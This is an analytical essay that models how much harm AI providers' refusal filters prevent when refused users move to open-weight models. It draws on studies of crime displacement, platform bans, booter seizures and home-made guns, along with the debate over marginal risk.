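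None of these firms can read a conversation held on a private machine. A fraudster who has already downloaded a capable model and has a computer that can run it doesn't need a hub, a cloud, an app store or a payment firm to write a phishing email. Other firms can intervene only once the fraudster acts outside that machine, such as by sending the email or collecting the money.

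## How much protection is lost when users go elsewhere

A refusal reduces harm only if the person refused gives up or has less success by another route. The protection lost through bypass therefore depends on how many people try again and how much damage they do when they succeed. The formula below is deliberately simple and does not come from the works cited.

### A formula for the loss

Suppose a provider's safeguards block a share b of the harmful attempts people make through its service. People try a share d of the blocked attempts again by another route, and d is the displacement rate. On average, each of these does k times as much harm as it would have done through the provider. Compared with having no safeguards, the provider prevents this share of the harm:

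b − bdk = b(1 − dk)

Suppose a filter blocks 80 of 100 attempts at misuse. If users retry 20 of the blocked attempts on an open-weight model that works half as well, those retries do as much harm as 10 attempts would have done on the original model, and the filter prevents 70% of the harm. If they retry 72 on a model that works 90% as well, the filter prevents only about 15%.

| Share tried again (d) | Relative harm (k) | Harm prevented when b = 0.8 |
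|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | −10% |

The filter is the same in every row, and the provider would report the same number of blocked requests.

A better filter hardly helps once most people have a good alternative. With d and k both at 0.9, blocking 95% of attempts instead of 80% would raise the harm prevented from 15% to 18%. Cutting d to 0.6 while still blocking 80% would raise it to 37%. A host or hub that makes the alternatives harder to use may then prevent more harm than the provider can.

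The filter can make things worse, as in the last row, because a hosted provider also watches for repeat offenders. Suppose that without refusals a scammer could carry out four scams, on average, before the provider noticed and closed the account. Refusals drive the scammer to a local model, where each scam is half as harmful but no provider can ban the scammer, who carries out ten. Ten scams at half the harm equal five at full harm, so k is 5/4, or 1.25. The value of k would be lower if bans were less effective, because a scammer who could open another account would carry out more than four scams on the hosted model.

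Averaging d and k across users can make the filter look more effective than it is, because the people most likely to try again are often the most skilled. Suppose half of the blocked harm would have come from professionals, with d and k both at 0.9, and half from amateurs, with d at 0.1 and k at 0.3. The average d is 0.5 and the average k is 0.6, which implies that the filter prevents 56% of the harm. Calculating dk separately for each group gives 0.81 and 0.03, an average of 0.42, so the filter actually prevents 46%.

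### Displacement of ordinary crime

Nobody has measured d for AI, but criminologists have long studied what offenders do when somebody blocks an opportunity. Offenders may move to another place, time, target or method, which is called displacement, or they may stop. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects and concluded that displacement was the exception rather than the rule. According to a summary by the POP Center, which publishes guides for police, evaluators found displacement in 26% of the instances where they looked for it. In 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell outside the project's target.

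The 26% measures how often any displacement appeared, whether a few offenders moved or nearly all of them, so it is not an estimate of d. Thirteen of the studies are more informative because they allowed a comparison between the crime a project prevented and the crime that moved nearby. When crime did move, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented, so dk was usually below 1. A value below 1 could still mean anything from strong protection to very little.

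Of the ways offenders respond to crime prevention, changing their method is the most similar to switching to an open-weight model after a provider refuses. Evaluators found this change in 11 of the 49 cases where they looked for it. Offenders move elsewhere less often than people expect because moving takes effort. The POP Center notes that a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. Career criminals and people who want money are more likely to continue, usually close by and with familiar methods.

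Switching to an unfiltered AI host requires no travel, and users can type the same request there, so distance and unfamiliarity protect less against AI misuse than against shoplifting. The crime figures may also understate how many offenders switch. The POP Center warns that evaluators can miss offenders who move to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

### Online bans and takedowns

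Online bans are a closer comparison because the alternative is often just another website. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites: r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters that Reddit restricted in February 2020, and r/Incels, an anti-feminist forum that it banned in November 2017. The researchers fitted trend lines to activity in the 120 days before and after Reddit's action against each community and estimated the break between them. Daily posts fell by 55% in the first community and 73% in the second.

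The researchers matched usernames across the old and new sites and found that, after moving, a typical matched user posted about 43% less in the Trump community and 31% less in the other. Posts per user were still higher on the new sites than in the old communities, because the people who moved had already been unusually active before the ban.

If each post counts as one unit of harm, dk was 0.45 for r/The_Donald and 0.27 for r/Incels. In the r/The_Donald community, the toxic share of posts that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats, also rose by 42%. Applying that rise to all of the community's posts would put its dk at about 0.64. The r/Incels community showed no significant change in toxicity.

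Other bans had different effects on the people who moved. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an analysis that found users banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab, a weakly moderated network, so k was probably above 1 for them. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* found that members of two other banned Reddit communities were generally less active on their new site.

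A study that follows a community to one new site misses anyone who went elsewhere. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using data from people paid to let a company track their browsing. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a network associated with the far right, on 11 January 2021, and it stayed offline until 25 February. The paper compared Parler's users with similar people who had used other fringe sites. On a given day, Parler's users became 10.9 percentage points more likely to visit other fringe sites on computers and 15.9 points more likely on phones. Their total use of fringe sites did not fall significantly, so dk was close to 1.

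*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of seizing booters, websites that sell attacks that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. The service can cost as little as a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 booter domains and took about half of the working services offline. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

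Some of the first fall may have been the usual Christmas dip. The recovery matters more for AI because it suggests that d can rise as people find new suppliers. Measuring d in the first month would therefore have made the seizures look effective.

| Measure | Approximate dk | Harm an AI filter would prevent at that dk, if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban of r/Incels | 0.27 | 58% |
| Restriction of r/The_Donald | 0.45 | 44% |
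| Parler's shutdown | 1 | 0% |
| Booter seizures, after six weeks | 1 | 0% |

The Reddit figures are probably too optimistic for fraud. A forum is useful only if other people are there, so closing it breaks up an audience that takes time to rebuild, but a fraudster using a model doesn't need an audience. Parler's users and the booters' customers could switch to similar services without learning new skills, much as an AI user can switch to an unfiltered host. But Parler's alternatives may have suited its users about as well as Parler did, whereas a hacker who needs the newest model loses capability by switching, which keeps k down until open-weight models catch up.

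Warnings may also discourage people from trying again. Vu and colleagues describe a British police campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements to warn people that booter attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped. An AI provider could put a similar warning in its refusals, where people would see it while deciding what to do next.

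### Home-made guns

The best comparison for running a model locally is making a gun at home, because both let people get for themselves what a gatekeeper might refuse them. Licensed gun dealers in the United States must run background checks on buyers. According to *Privately Made Firearms*, a 2022 report by ATF, the federal agency that regulates guns, few people made guns at home in the 1980s and 1990s because it took metalworking equipment and skill. Companies later sold kits that people with limited skills could assemble. Most sellers considered the kits unregulated, so people barred from owning guns could buy them without a background check.

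*Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) reports that police recovered 1,629 home-made guns at crime scenes in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, most of them built from kits. Dealers were still checking their customers, but making a gun at home had become much easier. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* estimates that home-made guns were about 20% of the crime guns recovered in that state by 2021. The other 80% does not show that background checks stopped most criminals, because people also steal guns or get somebody else to buy them. Nobody knows how many of the people who made a gun would have failed a check, so these figures do not give a value for d.

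In August 2022 a federal rule extended serial numbers and background checks to most kits for making guns at home. Recoveries of home-made guns grew by less than 1% in 2023, the smallest rise in seven years, according to NCJA, an association of criminal-justice agencies. In California, which had also passed strict state laws, recoveries in 2023 were over 23% below their 2021 peak, The Trace (2024) reported. In a December 2024 survey of gun owners by Fletcher and colleagues, 67% of those who had got their latest home-made gun within the past two years had gone through a background check for it, compared with 45% of those who had got theirs earlier. These percentages come from only 131 people, too few to isolate the rule's effect.

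The rule seems to have restored some protection by extending controls from finished guns to kits. A model hub is like a kit seller, but with weaker control. A person needs another kit for every new gun, but can use one downloaded model to write any number of phishing emails and can copy it for others. Police can also count the guns they seize, while a phishing email carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it.

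A 3D-printed gun is closer to an open-weight model, since people make it from a shared file on a machine they own. According to NCJA's account, the rule hardly affected these guns. They made up 16% of the home-made guns in the survey, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that ATF has noticed an increase in them. Some gun makers may therefore have responded to the rule by switching to 3D printing, which it does not cover.

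### Marginal risk

The added harm from open-weight models is usually called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that repeats facts about dangerous germs from Wikipedia adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

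Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how, and describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies had often reached different conclusions because they covered different steps.

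Kapoor and colleagues then tried the method on two threats. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, mainly because people could adapt open models to a particular victim. They judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals using an open model for this. They expected such judgements to go out of date. The second one, made in February 2024, now has, because an open-weight model can build working exploits by itself.

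In the formula, b(1 − dk) is the marginal risk of removing a provider's filter, as a share of the harm that people would do through its service without one. The marginal risk of publishing a new open-weight model includes any resulting loss of the filter's protection. If one release raised dk from 0.125 to 0.81, the share of harm the filter prevents would fall from 70% to 15%, and the release would be responsible for that drop of 55 percentage points.

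The same change could also come from ten releases that each remove about 5.5 points. Each developer could then correctly say that its model added little to what people could already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small additions accumulate into a large risk without anyone deciding to accept it.

The measured loss therefore depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The first comparison would show the whole 55-point loss, and the second would show only the latest step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that some developers compare a model with human performance and others with their own previous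 model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared the biological and hacking capabilities of its open-weight gpt-oss against a baseline of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and closed models. The comparison suits the decision to release a model's weights, which a developer cannot reverse, but Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises it as "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable tests.

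Hosted providers use the same reasoning about their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models when assessing risk. OpenAI, for example, said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

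Williams and colleagues argue that relaxing safeguards against misuse is harmless only if criminals know about the competitor's model and can switch to it easily, meaning d in the formula is close to 1. Since the two models are equally capable, k is close to 1 too. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable, especially when criminals would have to switch from a closed model to an open one.

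The formula also assumes that criminals gain nothing extra from using the two models together, because it treats the second model as a replacement for the first. Williams and colleagues think this assumption is unlikely to hold. A criminal could use each model for the part of a job it does best, so a second unfiltered model can add harm even if it is no better overall.

There is also a moral objection. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people, and that companies should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that no aviation regulator would let an airline lower its standards because a competitor had more fatal crashes. Marginal risk is still useful for predicting what one decision will change, but it cannot show whether the total risk is acceptable.

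The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would set precautions for an open-weight model by comparing its capabilities with those of the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would need only light measures. This could underestimate the risk, because the best closed models refuse many harmful requests, so a much weaker downloadable model can still be the most capable one that will help a criminal. The framework notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

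### What people gain by leaving

Kapoor and colleagues' method does not weigh risks against benefits, and leaving a hosted provider has considerable benefits. Lawful users, including people who defend against attacks, gain privacy, pay less and avoid mistaken refusals.

Open weights also benefit scientists. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which can make it impossible to repeat an experiment, while a downloaded model stays available. Some research also needs a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a project that simulated online behavior, including toxic posts. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best available. Some research, such as tracing where a model's biases come from, requires the training data as well as the weights.

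Open-weight models also reduce the power of a few companies to decide what AI may say or do. If many products depend on one closed model, its developer's mistakes and preferences affect all of them. Kapoor and colleagues caution that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power.

There is no good estimate of the economic value of open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of advanced models' economic effects and relied partly on research about open-source software. One study estimates that such software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. Open-source software shares some advantages with downloadable models, but the figure doesn't measure harm from misuse.

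### Who gains and who pays

In Ali and colleagues' formal model, consumers lose nothing when a middleman disappears, but the model leaves out third parties who could be harmed. When users leave an AI provider for an open-weight model, they get most of the gains, while much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the choice, such as someone who loses their savings to a scam and gains nothing from the scammer's freedom to switch models. Some gains do spread more widely, for example when a security team protects its customers' data or a scientist publishes a discovery.

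A provider might drop a filter even when keeping it would benefit society. Suppose that without the filter, people would use the provider's model to do $1 million of harm a month to outsiders, and that the filter blocks 80% of it. Running the filter costs the provider $40,000, and mistaken refusals cost lawful users $60,000 in lost work, so society benefits if the filter prevents more than $100,000 of harm.

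| dk | Harm prevented per month | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | $700,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.81 | $152,000 | $52,000 |
| 0.95 | $40,000 | −$60,000 |

Besides the $40,000, the provider itself loses $30,000 in profit when annoyed customers take their business to competitors. Suppose lawsuits and bad publicity make it pay for 5% of the harm people do through its service. The filter then saves it 5% of $800,000, or $40,000, but costs it $70,000. The provider would be better off without the filter even in the first row, where the filter is worth $600,000 a month to the provider and everyone else combined.

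If the provider had to pay for 10% of the harm, the filter would save it $80,000, so it would keep the filter even in the last row, where the filter costs society more than the harm it prevents. The provider's savings don't depend on dk, because nobody blames it for harm that people do with another company's model. A company can therefore keep a filter that protects its reputation long after most of the misuse has moved elsewhere.

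If cheaper alternatives raised the lost profit from $30,000 to $50,000, the filter would cost the provider $90,000 and save it $80,000. The provider would then have a reason to drop the filter, even though at a dk of 0.81 it would still be worth $52,000 a month to society.

The developer of an open-weight model faces a similar mismatch. In this example, a release that raised dk from 0.125 to 0.81 would add $548,000 a month to the harm. Lawful users might gain more or less than that from the model. The developer would pay for little of the harm and, because it gave the model away, would collect little of the gain, so its decision to publish is poor evidence about which is larger.
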